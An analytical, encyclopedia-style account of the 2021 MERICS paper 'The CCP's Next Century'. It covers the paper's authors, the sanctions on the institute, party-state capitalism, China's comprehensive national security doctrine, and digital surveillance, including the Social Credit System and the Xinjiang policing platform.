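# "The CCP's Next Century": the 2021 MERICS Paper on China's party-state and digital governance

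## The paper, its authors and the party centenary of 2021

*The CCP's Next Century* (2021), by Nis Grünberg, Claudia Wessling and colleagues, is a collection of essays on how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules under its general secretary, Xi Jinping. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published it in June 2021, a few weeks before the party's centenary on 1 July. The contributors say the party is tightening its hold on the economy, governing through data and digital technology, and treating almost every field of policy as a matter of national security. They write mainly for Europeans who deal with China, and end with advice to European governments and companies.

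Grünberg wrote the introduction and the chapter on the economy. Katja Drinhausen, who works on Chinese law and human rights, and John Lee, a former official in the Australian defence and foreign affairs departments, wrote the chapter on digital governance. Helena Legarda, a specialist in Chinese defence and foreign policy, wrote the chapter on national security. Mikko Huotari, the institute's executive director, wrote the closing outlook. Wessling, a former news agency journalist who ran the institute's publications, edited the volume with Grünberg but has no chapter of her own.

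Grünberg studies how the party and the organs of government fit together. He came to the subject partly through business, with a doctorate from Copenhagen Business School, publications on the Chinese energy sector and work on the reform of state-owned enterprises, which are managed commercially but under party authority. He was a senior analyst at MERICS when the paper came out and is now a lead analyst there, according to *The CCP at 100*, the institute's page of interviews, podcasts and comments on the anniversary.

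### The institute and its series

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and was its only funder until 2018. From 2019 to 2023, the period in which the paper appeared, the institute sought further money from public and private bodies, according to MERICS's *Advisory board* page. MERICS's yearly income overviews begin in 2023, when it reported that the foundation still supplied 66 per cent of a budget of about 3.5 million euros. In 2024 the share fell to 52.6 per cent of just under 4 million, according to MERICS's *Transparency* statement. The German government decided that year to add 500,000 euros a year, and the governments of France and Japan also support the research. The institute's rules bar it from accepting money from anti-democratic actors or anyone beholden to them.

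*The CCP's Next Century* is number 10 in the MERICS Papers on China series. The series began in 2016 with *China's Core Executive*, edited by Matthias Stepan and Sebastian Heilmann, the institute's founding president. A reviewer for the Russian International Affairs Council found that first volume interesting both as the debut of a young institute's series and as original research. Its contributors included well-known outsiders such as the historian Roderick MacFarquhar and the economist Barry Naughton. All the contributors to the 2021 paper worked at MERICS, so it is closer to the institute's own view of China.

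### What a party-state is

China has parallel party and government offices. A province has a governor, who runs its government, and a party secretary, who outranks the governor. In Beijing the State Council is the government's cabinet, while the Politburo and its Standing Committee (seven men in 2021) lead the party and decide major policy. Xi is both general secretary of the party and president of the country. Scholars call this a party-state because party bodies direct government bodies and overlap with them.

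The party had 91.9 million members in 2019, about 6.6 per cent of the population and a fifth more than in 2008. Grünberg and colleagues use party statistics to show that it is becoming more elite. Between 2009 and 2019 the share of members with academic degrees rose from 35.7 to 50.7 per cent, while the share of workers and farmers fell from 39.7 to 34.8 per cent. Joining takes at least two years. The local party cell, the basic unit in a workplace or neighbourhood, assigns two members to supervise the candidate and interviews at least eight colleagues, neighbours and acquaintances. A one-year trial membership follows.

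Grünberg and Drinhausen's earlier study for the institute, *The Party leads on everything*, traced considerable changes in the party's control over the state. Mao Zedong ran political life through a revolutionary party and kept the state administration to a minimum. After Deng Xiaoping took over, the party reduced its role and a technocratic administration developed alongside the market. Xi has expanded the party's role again, but he wants it disciplined and has kept the state apparatus in place.

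Heilmann's introduction to the 2016 volume gives the reason as party leaders saw it. Between 1992 and 2012 the centre had delegated many economic and administrative decisions to lower levels, officials and businessmen had built informal networks that bypassed the chain of command, and corruption was endemic. On taking office in 2012, Xi began a long anti-corruption campaign and moved decisions into new central party bodies. In 2013 he created and chaired committees on cybersecurity, national security and economic reform that ranked above the ministries. The party named him its "core" leader in 2016, and in March 2018 China removed the two-term limit on the presidency. Analysts outside MERICS read these events similarly. *China Politics 2025*, a forecast by the American think tank MacroPolo, says the earlier trend towards separating party and state has decisively reversed.

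Heilmann also saw a drawback. Under Deng and his successor Jiang Zemin, local governments had tried out reforms before the centre adopted them nationally. Xi never forbade such trials and even praised them in speeches, but officials who feared the disciplinary inspectors had little reason to risk an experiment, and many simply waited. Heilmann concluded that further centralisation would probably make the system more fragile and slower to correct its mistakes.

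### The forecast of 2016

Heilmann, Björn Conrad and Huotari end the same volume with four scenarios for the next three to ten years, each named after a leader. In the "Xi system", power stays concentrated at party headquarters, backed by discipline, security organs and information technology. The "Deng system" returns to decentralised experimentation. The "Putin system" relies on a strongman and the security services while the party's institutions stagnate. In the "Yeltsin system", the party breaks up into feuding oligarchies.

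The three authors thought the Xi system, a "centralised and disciplined party and security state", was the most likely outcome for 2016 to 2018. They expected a milder version of it for 2018 to 2025. Slower growth or failed reforms would force the centre to give local governments more say in economic policy, but it would keep its control over politics, public security and foreign affairs. They ruled out a gradual move to liberal democracy for the foreseeable future. Heilmann was less sure than his staff that the Xi system would hold. In a press interview, preserved by News Sniffer as *How the Communist Party Guided China to Success*, he doubted that the party could contain social change and asked what would happen to a system tailored to Xi if Xi became seriously ill.

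Five years later, in *Outlook*, Huotari returned to the forecast, which was partly his own, though he credited it only to "MERICS authors". He found "few signs of moderation and concessions" and wrote that China's leaders were building a system that was less efficient but largely effective and "anti-fragile". He reached this verdict with four years of the forecast period still to run. He also left the supporting detail to the other chapters and did not test whether provinces had gained or lost room in economic policy, the specific point on which the 2016 authors had expected the centre to give way. Still, he was conceding that the institute had underestimated Xi's willingness to bear the economic cost of control.

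### Grünberg's thesis: an anti-fragile China

Grünberg explains the term "anti-fragile" in his introduction. He starts with Chinese leaders' belief that their system has proved itself superior, and grants that four decades of rapid growth give this confidence some basis. Donald Trump's first presidency, the failure of most Western governments to curb Covid-19, and the weakening of the US-led international order strengthened it. A party slogan of the time expressed the mood as "The West is in chaos, China is in order".

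Yet the same leaders regard this as the hardest period of the party's rule and see threats to it everywhere. The two attitudes are compatible. Grünberg writes that the leadership takes the party-state's performance and stability, relative to other countries, as proof of its legitimacy. By that reasoning, a financial crash, an epidemic or a cut in the supply of foreign technology would count as evidence against the system itself.

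Chinese leaders also know of weaknesses inside the system. Ministries pull in different directions, and local officials carry out central policy selectively. Xi's answer, in Grünberg's account, is to turn to three tools that the party has long used:

- Centralisation gathers authority around Xi and turns the centre's decisions into blueprints for the whole country, under the name of "top-level design".
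- Mobilisation sends party organisations and ordinary citizens into action behind a common goal. It used to belong to campaigns, and Xi is making it a normal way to govern. Grünberg's main example is the response to Covid-19, during which the party reached deeper into social services, public administration and security.
- Control keeps officials in line through repeated audits, visits from inspection teams and anti-corruption cases, which have often fallen on people who neglected Xi's priorities. Surveillance networks extend it to the private lives of citizens.

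Party leaders apply these tools across very different fields. Grünberg calls the resulting economic system party-state capitalism, a working market in which the party can steer the main flows of capital. Digital technology both improves public services and widens surveillance. The doctrine of "comprehensive national security" covers matters as different as education and supply chains.

The overall aim is to make China anti-fragile, which goes further than making it resilient. If a foreign government cut off the supply of advanced chips, a fragile economy would stall, and a resilient one would get by on stocks and substitutes. An anti-fragile economy would end up with its own chip industry, removing the weakness. Grünberg also counts the ability to exploit weaknesses that a crisis exposes in others as part of anti-fragility.

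Grünberg insists that Xi's reforms are about more than personal power and amount to a long-term effort to cement the party-state as a form of government. But in his closing pages he writes that Xi has eliminated rivals, filled senior posts with loyalists and left no successor in sight, and he expects Xi to stay unchallenged for at least another five-year term. This is a little at odds with his claim, because institutions that depend so heavily on one man are exposed to the shock that Heilmann had worried about. Grünberg offers no answer to this problem in the introduction.

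Grünberg does not claim that the project will succeed. He calls the sustainability of this kind of authoritarianism "unclear" and points to the government's growing spending on its security apparatus, which is surprising given its leaders' confidence in their model. He warns that forcing a varied population into a single vision of society disenfranchises ethnic and political minorities and may deepen existing rifts. He also leaves open whether constant pressure on officials will make government more uniform across China. In the printed version, but not the web version (Grünberg, in *Unlocking anti-fragile China*), he adds that many observers think centralisation harms local innovation. The two versions also differ on China's economic goal for 2035, which is middle-income status in print and high-income status online.

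Grünberg therefore treats anti-fragility as something that Chinese leaders are attempting. Huotari goes further, writing that they are already assembling such a system, although he too lists serious weaknesses: hidden costs from Xi's break with the party's succession rules, an exhausted society, high debt and dependence on foreign components. Both infer the leadership's thinking from speeches, slogans and observed policy, and Huotari concedes that outsiders know too little about deliberations at the top. The confidence that Grünberg describes is well documented in public messages, but there is much less evidence that the leaders feel it privately.

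### The sanctions on MERICS

The Chinese government had already sanctioned the paper's publisher, MERICS, by the time the paper appeared. On 22 March 2021 the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada imposed coordinated sanctions on four Chinese officials and a police authority over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) responded to the EU the same day by sanctioning ten people and four entities, which it accused of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation". The four entities were MERICS, the Alliance of Democracies Foundation in Denmark, the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and the Political and Security Committee of the EU Council. The ministry barred the listed individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted all the targets and their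 associated institutions from doing business with China. MERICS (2021) regretted the decision, rejected the allegations and promised to continue its research.

Legarda's chapter presents these sanctions as evidence that the party now tries to police what people abroad say about China. She counts four sanctioned entities on the EU side and cites the ministry's announcement in a note, but does not mention that one of them was her employer. Grünberg refers to the episode in his introduction and does not mention this either. The ministry's text confirms the facts in Legarda's account, so the omission does not damage her argument. Readers should still have learned from the paper that its publisher was a party to the dispute.

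In November 2021 an unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador met MERICS and is understood to have discussed rolling back China's sanctions on the institute, according to Lo's *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*. The visit coincided with an EU agreement to extend its own sanctions. Two years later the entry ban was still in force, and Huotari told Table.Media that he could not foresee when his staff could travel to China again (*Mikko Huotari*, 2023).

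The Chinese government lifted its sanctions on members and committees of the European Parliament on 30 April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. In July 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman answered questions about the former member Reinhard Bütikofer, and Global Times' *Chinese FM confirms restriction removal on former EU lawmaker Reinhard Buetikofer* (2025) treats the exchange as confirmation that the restrictions on Bütikofer had also been lifted. Neither the Chinese government nor MERICS is known to have announced the lifting of sanctions on the institute, so they probably still stand in December 2026, though the last firm confirmation came from Huotari in November 2023.

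## The argument of 2021 on the economy and national security

At the end of 2018, private firms made up 84.1 per cent of all enterprises in China and state-controlled firms 1.3 per cent, according to census results published by the State Council of China (2019). In *Party-state capitalism under Xi*, Grünberg acknowledges that most of the economy is a highly competitive market. But he argues that Xi has given the party enough means to direct it towards political goals, and that the leadership accepts some inefficiency as a result.

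### From state capitalism to party-state capitalism

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai had already proposed Grünberg's name for this system, "party-state capitalism", in 2020. They thought it described China better than "state capitalism", the older term for an economy with markets and private firms in which the state stays dominant as an owner or shareholder. Their abstract, on the Harvard page for Rithmire (2020), lists three signs of the shift from state capitalism to party-state capitalism: the party-state was encroaching on markets, state and private ownership were blending in their functions and interests, and dealings with foreign capital had become political. *Party-state capitalism in China*, the later journal version, says that the party's survival now trumps developmental goals.

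Party-state capitalism differs from state capitalism in both tools and motive. Under state capitalism, an outsider could judge the state's influence over a firm fairly well from its list of shareholders, but under party-state capitalism even a firm with no state shareholders may have to follow the party's wishes. The three political scientists also saw gaps in the party's hold over capital, and thought the party's drive for control had caused some of them.

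Jude Blanchette, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reached a similar view in a different way. "China Inc." was a common label for a group of large, mostly state-owned companies that worked with planners in Beijing and depended on subsidies. In *From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”*, Blanchette (2020) described instead a looser "ecosystem" of state, private and mixed firms, in which outsiders can no longer tell where the party's influence ends and a firm's autonomy begins. Much of the change was in how the state used its money. The agency that oversees the central government's companies had long given them orders directly. Under a 2013 policy, it was to move from "managing enterprises" to "managing capital", passing its wishes to state investment companies, which would vote as shareholders or speak up on company boards.

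Blanchette's main illustration is the Greek port of Piraeus. The state shipping group COSCO gained majority ownership, Huawei won the contract to replace the port's computer network, two state banks obtained licences to operate in Greece, and State Grid invested USD 352 million in the Greek electricity grid. This is good evidence that Chinese firms help one another enter new markets, but weaker evidence that Beijing directs them, since suppliers and banks from any country tend to follow their large customers abroad. Blanchette stresses that many firms pursue their own aims, which sometimes clash with the government's.

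Grünberg cites both works and adds little to their definition, but he connects the model to the leadership's belief that it copes better with shocks. He quotes Liu He, then China's most senior economic planner, who concluded from the 2008 financial crisis that the world was waiting for a new theory of how to govern an economy. Pearson and her co-authors explain the model mainly by the party's concern for its survival, whereas Grünberg gives at least as much weight to the party's confidence.

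### Four channels of control

State-owned firms are the oldest channel. According to Grünberg's figures, they produce 20 to 25 per cent of GDP, a share that has hardly changed for years, and employ at least 60 million people. They dominate energy, transport and public utilities. Huawei was the only private company among the ten largest non-financial firms by revenue in 2020. The central government directly oversees 96 "national champions", and the party vets their leaders.

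State firms are less efficient and less profitable than private ones, and in 2013 the party promised the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources. Two years later, new guidelines made party leadership the core of corporate governance in state firms. They gave each firm's party group formal power over strategy, major investments, senior appointments and matters of national security. The leadership also uses these firms to soften economic shocks, and told them to hire when the pandemic hit the job market in early 2020.

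State guidance funds extend the party's reach to companies the state does not own. These state-backed investment funds raise capital for industries the government has given priority. Grünberg counts more than 1,700 of them, controlling around USD 700 billion. The best known, set up in 2014 to build a Chinese semiconductor industry, raised over USD 50 billion in two rounds and invested in both private and state companies. Its managers are accountable for their returns, which is meant to impose more discipline than the old cash gifts to state firms did. Profit is still secondary, and the government backs several competitors at once in the hope that a few breakthroughs will outweigh the losses.

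There have been plenty of losses. Grünberg mentions bankruptcies, illicit use of money and careless investments, and says the flood of capital encouraged people to found tens of thousands of chip companies within a few years. Blanchette likens the approach to venture capital and doubts that China can afford the waste as easily with 2 per cent growth as it could with 6. Neither author has figures for what the funds earned or how many of their companies succeeded, so the USD 700 billion is a measure of the government's effort but little guide to its results.

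The party works inside private firms through its cells. Grünberg writes that company law requires a cell in any firm with at least three party members, a rule that small firms long treated as a formality. Under Xi the party has asked more of the cells, and its regulations encourage them to recruit their leaders from the firm's management. In a September 2020 document, the party told its United Front Department, which handles relations with groups outside the party, to do more ideological work among private businesses. Two days later, Ye Qing, a vice chairman of the official business federation, suggested that firms set up audit departments under the party organisation to watch for "unusual behavior" by employees and investigate rule-breaking.

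Some cities also placed officials in private firms. In 2019 Hangzhou sent 100 officials to 100 firms, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. The city said it wanted to smooth the firms' dealings with local authorities. Grünberg points out that the postings also gave the party-state a regular source of information inside the companies.

He treats calls for patriotic loyalty as a separate channel. In July 2020, Xi told business leaders that great entrepreneurs feel responsible for their country and link their company's growth to national prosperity. Foreign companies come under similar pressure. HSBC publicly backed the Hong Kong security law in 2020, and in March 2021 H&M and Adidas faced boycotts in China after voicing concern about forced labour in Xinjiang's cotton industry.

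Grünberg concedes that the party's control over business has considerable limits. Party cells in private firms are meant to be consulted but have no formal power to make decisions, and the firms have no legal duty to obey party rules. Local officials shirk policies they find unreasonable. The party confines its biggest efforts at control to large or important firms, and for most companies the patriotic language is "ideological window dressing". Most firms, he writes, operate freely by following the law and staying out of politics. The "organic" union of party and economy he describes is therefore what the leadership wants, and it fits a few hundred large companies much better than the millions of small ones.

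In *Jude Blanchette on the Chinese Communist Party at 100*, a MERICS interview for the centenary, Blanchette rejected the idea that party cells were a return to central planning. He thought the leadership saw them almost as a precondition for governing a more complex China. On this view, party leaders give firms more commercial freedom because they have someone inside to raise the alarm.

### Do 73 per cent of private companies have a party cell?

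One figure in the volume would make party cells look far more pervasive than Grünberg's concessions suggest. In an infographic, Grünberg and colleagues state that 73 per cent of China's 15.61 million private companies have a party cell, or about 11.4 million companies. The chapter on the economy repeats the claim as "more than 70 percent of all private companies" and attributes it to the party, but its endnote cites the institute's own infographic. Another MERICS centenary page says that the cells were established "in 2018 alone", which implies that the party created them all in one year.

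The party's own totals rule this out. It had 4.57 million primary-level organisations at the end of 2017, according to Shanghai Daily's *Party membership at 89.56m by 2017-end*, which reports the annual statistics of the party's Organization Department. That number includes organisations in villages, government offices, public institutions and state firms as well as private companies. *Centralized leadership*, an earlier study for the institute by Shih and Lohse-Friedrich, put the number in private and foreign firms at 1.8 million. If each of those belonged to a different private company, they would cover about 12 per cent of the 15.61 million. Small firms can share a cell, but each cell would have to serve six firms on average to close the gap.

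The infographic most likely combines a percentage from one source with a total from another. The 15.61 million comes from the national economic census, which counted every private firm at the end of 2018, however small. The infographic's stated source is the Organization Department, which seems to use a much shorter list of firms. According to the economist Zhang, in *Chinese Communist Party needs to curtail its presence in private businesses*, the department reported cells in 68 per cent of non-state enterprises at the end of 2016. If there were about 1.8 million cells at the time, the department's list held roughly 2.6 million firms. A year later, the statistics bureau counted 14.369 million private enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's private firms rising to prominence in past 70 years* (2019). It is unclear how the department chooses its firms, but it may leave out those with too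 few party members to form a cell.

A third estimate comes from an official survey of 3,973 private firms, which MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* draws on. In 2018, 48.3 per cent of these firms had party organisations, up from 35.6 per cent in 2012. Of the firms without one, 84 per cent said they employed too few party members. The sample must lean towards larger firms, because 48.3 per cent of 15.61 million firms would again exceed the party's total number of organisations. Among the 500 largest private companies, 92.4 per cent had one.

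The legal scholar Hawes (2022) used the party's annual statistics in *Has the Communist Party of China (CPC) increased its control over private corporations?* to estimate that only about 7 per cent of all private firms had party cells. He also found that the number of firms with cells fell by about 400,000 between 2017 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's rising trend.

The paper's figure is therefore at least six times too high for private companies as a whole, but roughly right, and even a little low, for the large companies that Grünberg says the party cares about most. His argument still holds, but a reader who accepted the infographic's figure would badly overestimate the party's presence in ordinary Chinese businesses.

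### The Ant Group case

Grünberg's main example of how the party treats a large private company is Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Ant owns the payment service Alipay, which had over a billion users, and it had lent about 1.7 trillion yuan to consumers, roughly an eighth of the Chinese market. Grünberg and colleagues set out what happened to it:

- On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder, criticised China's state banks as "pawnshops" at a finance conference.
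- On 2 November the central bank and other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives, days before the company was due to sell shares in what would have been the largest stock market flotation in history. The sale did not go ahead, and Ma largely disappeared from public view in the following weeks.
- On 10 April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba USD 2.8 billion, about 4 per cent of its 2019 revenue, for monopolistic behaviour.
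- On 12 April they forced Ant to begin restructuring itself into a holding company. New rules also restricted its lending and gave state banks a larger share of the business.

Grünberg calls regulation and political control "two sides of one coin" in this case. Ant needed regulation because it had grown very large in a poorly regulated industry. Guo Shuqing, the chief financial regulator, said that such companies helped the economy but carried risks that the state had to prevent. Any government might have stepped in, but Chinese leaders also regard a financial crisis as a threat to their rule. Chen Yixin, a senior official in the party's legal apparatus, warned that financial risks could spill over into "social stability or even political security". On this view, a lender that could bring down banks and a billionaire who publicly belittles the regulators are both political problems.

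The evidence for political discipline is more mixed than Grünberg's phrase "pledge of allegiance" suggests. Regulators collected pledges from 34 internet companies, but the companies promised to stop locking in their users, an ordinary aim of competition policy. There is stronger evidence in the fact that the news site Huxiu went offline for a month after defending Ma's criticism, and that Tencent, which was not the target of the case, announced a charity programme worth 50 billion yuan.

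The summons came nine days after the speech, which also suggests a connection. The timing is not conclusive, because regulators who feared for Ant's investors had good reason to act before the shares went on sale. The authorities may also have had another motive. An endnote in the chapter cites a Wall Street Journal report that they blocked the sale after investigating who stood to profit from it.

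Grünberg thought the party would tolerate the dominance of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei rather than nationalise them, as long as they supported its priorities, including the technological breakthroughs set out in the five-year plan. The party needs these companies to be both innovative and obedient, and Ma had complained in his speech that outdated bureaucracy was holding back innovation.

### Comprehensive national security

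Legarda finds the same habit of treating economic risks as political ones throughout Chinese policy. In April 2014, at the first meeting of the party's new National Security Commission, Xi introduced the concept of "comprehensive national security". By 2021 it covered 16 types of security, including traditional ones such as military, territorial and political security, as well as culture, technology, the environment, natural resources, China's interests overseas, the deep sea, the polar regions and space. Legarda expected the list to grow.

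Legarda describes three periods. After 1949 the leadership worried about invasion and "counterrevolutionary elements" at home. From the late 1970s it added issues such as economic security and transnational crime, but put growth first and was willing to compromise with the West to achieve it. Xi put security ahead of growth. She attributes this to growing instability after the 2008 financial crisis and to the American turn towards Asia. Later events confirmed his fears, above all the US sanctions that exposed China's dependence on foreign chips. New laws on national security, intelligence and cybersecurity support the doctrine.

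Legarda's central claim is that development has become subordinate to security. This goes further than the official slogan, in which development is "the basis for security" and security "the condition for development", so that each depends on the other. Legarda bases the claim on the government's willingness to accept damage to valuable relationships when it felt under attack. For example, its sanctions of March 2021 made European ratification of a long-awaited investment agreement less likely. Grünberg's observation that the party tolerates inefficiency for the sake of control also supports this claim. But a government that puts security first in a dispute with Brussels can still favor growth in its budget, and Legarda does not examine how the leadership settles such conflicts at home.

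The most important change for foreigners is that China now applies its laws to what people do in other countries. Legarda's main example is the National Security Law for Hong Kong, which Beijing passed on 30 June 2020 after the mass protests of the previous year. It covers subversion, secession, terrorism and "collusion" with foreign entities, and it applies even to foreigners who live elsewhere and have no connection with Hong Kong. On paper, a Canadian who calls for Hong Kong's independence while in Toronto could be breaking this law.

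China had claimed a similar but narrower reach in a 2011 amendment to the Criminal Law, which covered people who finance activities against national security. Legarda cites the case of Lee Henley Hu Xiang, a citizen of Belize whom prosecutors charged under that law in April 2020. They accused him of funding "hostile elements" in the United States and of colluding with foreign forces to intervene in Hong Kong. Police had arrested him in Guangzhou, so the case shows that China will prosecute people in its custody for what they do abroad, but not that it can enforce these laws in other countries. Legarda expects the wider reach of Chinese law to change how companies and individuals weigh the risks of travelling to China. She also warns that foreign companies with a presence there are likely to be caught between the party's demands and their own values and interests.

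China can use trade pressure against more distant countries. After the Australian government called for an investigation into the origins of Covid-19 in April 2020, China suspended imports of Australian beef and barley and opened an anti-dumping case against Australian wine. Legarda sees these measures as a defence of China's reputation, which the doctrine treats as a security interest. She also notes the irony that in May 2021 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told the G7 countries to stop "stretching the national security concept".

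Legarda expected this behaviour to intensify and to backfire, since a government that alienates potential partners in the name of security may become more isolated. She thought party leaders were confident they would prevail anyway.

### Huotari's advice to Europe

In his outlook, Huotari sets out the consequences for Europe. He calls a level playing field in China a pipe dream and tells companies to stop hoping for one. He says they will have to run their Chinese operations more locally, show that they contribute to China's development, and in some cases choose between China and other major markets.

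He writes that governments should pool their forecasting, simulate crises in advance and invest in expertise on China at every level from cities to the EU. They should define their vital interests and base a consistent policy on them. He wants Europeans to agree on an approach that combines "open strategic competition with principled precaution". This means responding in a proportionate and coordinated way when China breaks international law, trading more with other countries and cooperating closely with the United States and like-minded market economies. It also means spending on innovation at home rather than undermining competitors.

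Huotari also warns against going too far. He says Europe should keep talking to China, cooperate where necessary, avoid symbolic gestures and not turn the whole relationship into a security matter. His colleague's account of a government that does the opposite supports this advice, which is sensible but hard to apply. He wants policy to start from "clearly defined national security challenges", but almost any trade with a party-state that steers private firms could count as one. He does not say which industries or dependencies Europe should tackle first, or how much it should be willing to pay to reduce them.

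## The argument of 2021 on digital governance

For two decades Chinese leaders have treated "informatization", their term for applying digital technology throughout society and government, as essential to economic growth and to China's standing abroad. Drinhausen and Lee (2021), in *The CCP in 2021*, argue that the party uses this technology both to offer people better public services, which it hopes will strengthen their trust in its rule, and to monitor and censor them in case they turn against it.

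Drinhausen and Lee think the party has managed to control the internet, which Bill Clinton once compared to "nailing jello to a wall", and that the online economy has still flourished. In early 2021 China had almost a billion internet users, about a fifth of the world's total. Many of them shopped, paid bills and dealt with the authorities on their phones, which gave the government users for its online services and a great deal of data.

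### Smart governance

The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2021 gave a central place to smart governance, in which officials use data and digital services to run the administration, serve the public and detect risks. The government had been building a national system of online services since 2016 so that citizens "do not have to appear in person more than once". Users increasingly prove their identity with a digital ID or a face scan, which saves long journeys in a country of China's size. In Fuzhou, one city app lets residents buy bus tickets, manage their social security, register a business and pay for electricity or a doctor's visit. About 60 per cent of the population used some online government service, according to an infographic by Grünberg and colleagues.

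A digital social security card makes it easier to claim benefits outside one's home region, which has long been difficult for China's more than 200 million internal migrants. The government had issued it to over 460 million people, about a third of the 1.34 billion who held a social security card of any kind. Drinhausen and Lee do not say how many migrants had used it to claim benefits. Online medical consultations are meant to serve regions with few doctors and to hold down costs as the population ages.

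The government also wants its agencies to pool their data so that officials can decide more quickly who deserves a licence or public money. Officials hope the pooled data will also help them predict risks early, from pollution and epidemics to political unrest, so the system's service and control functions overlap. Since late 2019 the authorities have been building a network of public databases on the behaviour of companies, associations, individuals and public bodies, under the label "internet + monitoring".

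### The Social Credit System

Drinhausen and Lee's most prominent example of this data-gathering is the Social Credit System, which they describe as a record of whether individuals, companies and institutions comply with laws and regulations, with each identified by a unified number. Many people outside China believed instead that the system gave every citizen a single score for good behaviour.

Drinhausen and her colleague Vincent Brussee had examined the system in detail in MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published in March 2021 and updated a year later. Courts and agencies blacklist serious offenders, whom several agencies then punish jointly. This is meant to stop a company that sells unsafe food in one city from starting afresh in another. In 28 model cities, the number of people and companies on the blacklists equalled about 0.5 per cent of the population, and 70 to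 90 per cent of the entries concerned people who could pay a court-ordered debt but had not. Officials can still abuse the lists. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum.

Drinhausen and Brussee also found that the system relied heavily on Excel sheets and human decisions. For various sectoral blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of records reached the central databases. They called it the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes, so it is an odd leading example for a chapter on government by data. Drinhausen and Lee cite the study but omit this finding.

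### Who has to protect personal data?

In a 2019 survey that Drinhausen and Lee cite, more than 77 per cent of internet users said excessive data collection or leaks had affected them. Both companies and public authorities were responsible. In mid-2021 the government was preparing China's first Personal Information Protection Law and restrictions on facial recognition and AI.

Drinhausen and Lee expected the new rules to bind companies more tightly than the state. Government departments would have to meet higher standards than before, but would face looser limits than companies on what they could collect and share, with broad exemptions for national and public security. Under such rules, a shopping app might have to stop collecting its customers' face scans while the police could continue to collect face scans. In their view, this is because the party-state regards personal data mainly as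 a resource for governing and for economic growth. A MERICS summary of Chinese policy documents includes both aims in a single task, which is to rein in data abuse by private actors, "but ensure state access".

The law was still a draft, so this was a forecast, but it followed closely from the published exemptions. Drinhausen and Lee also saw a disadvantage for China. Because foreign governments knew that Beijing could demand information from Chinese companies, they had begun to treat Huawei, ZTE and ByteDance with suspicion.

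### From platforms to neighbourhood officials

Online control starts with the internet companies. From the mid-2000s, the government gradually shut the large foreign platforms out of the market, and Chinese firms replaced them. To keep their licences, these firms must review content and accept supervision, including from party committees in their own offices. New rules in January 2021 made the platforms responsible for policing social media accounts. The authorities also want them to remove material that could harm public morality or political security "even if not illegal".

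The party worries most about criticism that spreads quickly and could lead to street protests. It has been far more tolerant of nationalist anger, such as the calls to boycott foreign brands over Xinjiang cotton.

Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET research centre, shows how the pressure works in practice. In November 2018 Zhuang Rongwen, the new head of the central internet regulator, summoned executives of WeChat and Sina Weibo and accused the largest internet companies of "breeding chaos in the media". Over the next two years local party committees set up their own cyberspace commissions. One district in the city of Tangshan gave its commission a target of reporting at least 600 "pieces of negative public opinion" a year. Fedasiuk thinks that most of what the censors delete is probably spam, fraud or pornography, and that no outsider knows how much is political.

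Offline control begins with identifying people. Passengers on trains and long-distance buses must register under their real names and pass identity checks. Cameras cover streets, stations, taxis, schools, places of worship and restaurants. For the online magazine ChinaFile, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg studied 76,000 government procurement notices and examined the surveillance plans of Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in southern China. Under those plans, a tourist climbing the local mountain would pass at least ten places where a camera could capture her face, from the bus station to the statue of a goddess at the summit.

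People do much of the remaining work. Under "grid management", which Chinese cities began testing in the 2000s, local governments divide neighbourhoods into small units and pay workers to monitor the residents of each. A former mayor of Guangzhou estimated that a worker responsible for 200 families could learn the basic facts about all of them in about three months. These workers, along with police and party officials, enter what they learn into apps and databases, settle disputes and try to prevent protests. Other apps invite citizens to report suspicious behaviour or an "incorrect" understanding of the party's history.

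Drinhausen and Lee see this connection between digital tools and older forms of supervision as a key feature of Chinese surveillance. They add that automation was often still relatively low, especially in systems that local authorities had partly built, although the government was pushing for common standards. Batke and Ohlberg likewise call the national system an "unfinished patchwork", and ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* notes that no single database holds all the country's surveillance data. In most of China in 2021, then, the authorities could not track everyone automatically and relied a good deal on forms filled in by neighbourhood workers.

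### The Xinjiang platform

Control is most intense in minority regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang. Most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live in Xinjiang, where the police run a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Drinhausen and Lee describe it briefly and rely on one source, Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the platform and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it.

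The platform gets some of its data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials type in much of the rest, including a person's height, blood type and car colour, during home visits and street checks. The platform links all of it to the person's national identity number.

It then flags behaviour that the authorities consider abnormal. The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, gave up their smartphones, or seldom use their front door. It also marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Many of the rules seem simple. For example, if someone drives a car registered to another person, the platform prompts officials to investigate. An officer receives the case as a "mission", questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches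 their phone, and reports whether they seem suspicious.

A leaked bulletin from the Xinjiang Party Committee, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), shows where this could lead. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. They detained another 706 on criminal grounds, placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being, in some cases because the person had moved away, the phone was registered under a false name or the identity papers belonged to someone who had died. These four groups make up about 98 per cent of the people flagged, so the checks seem to have cleared hardly anyone.

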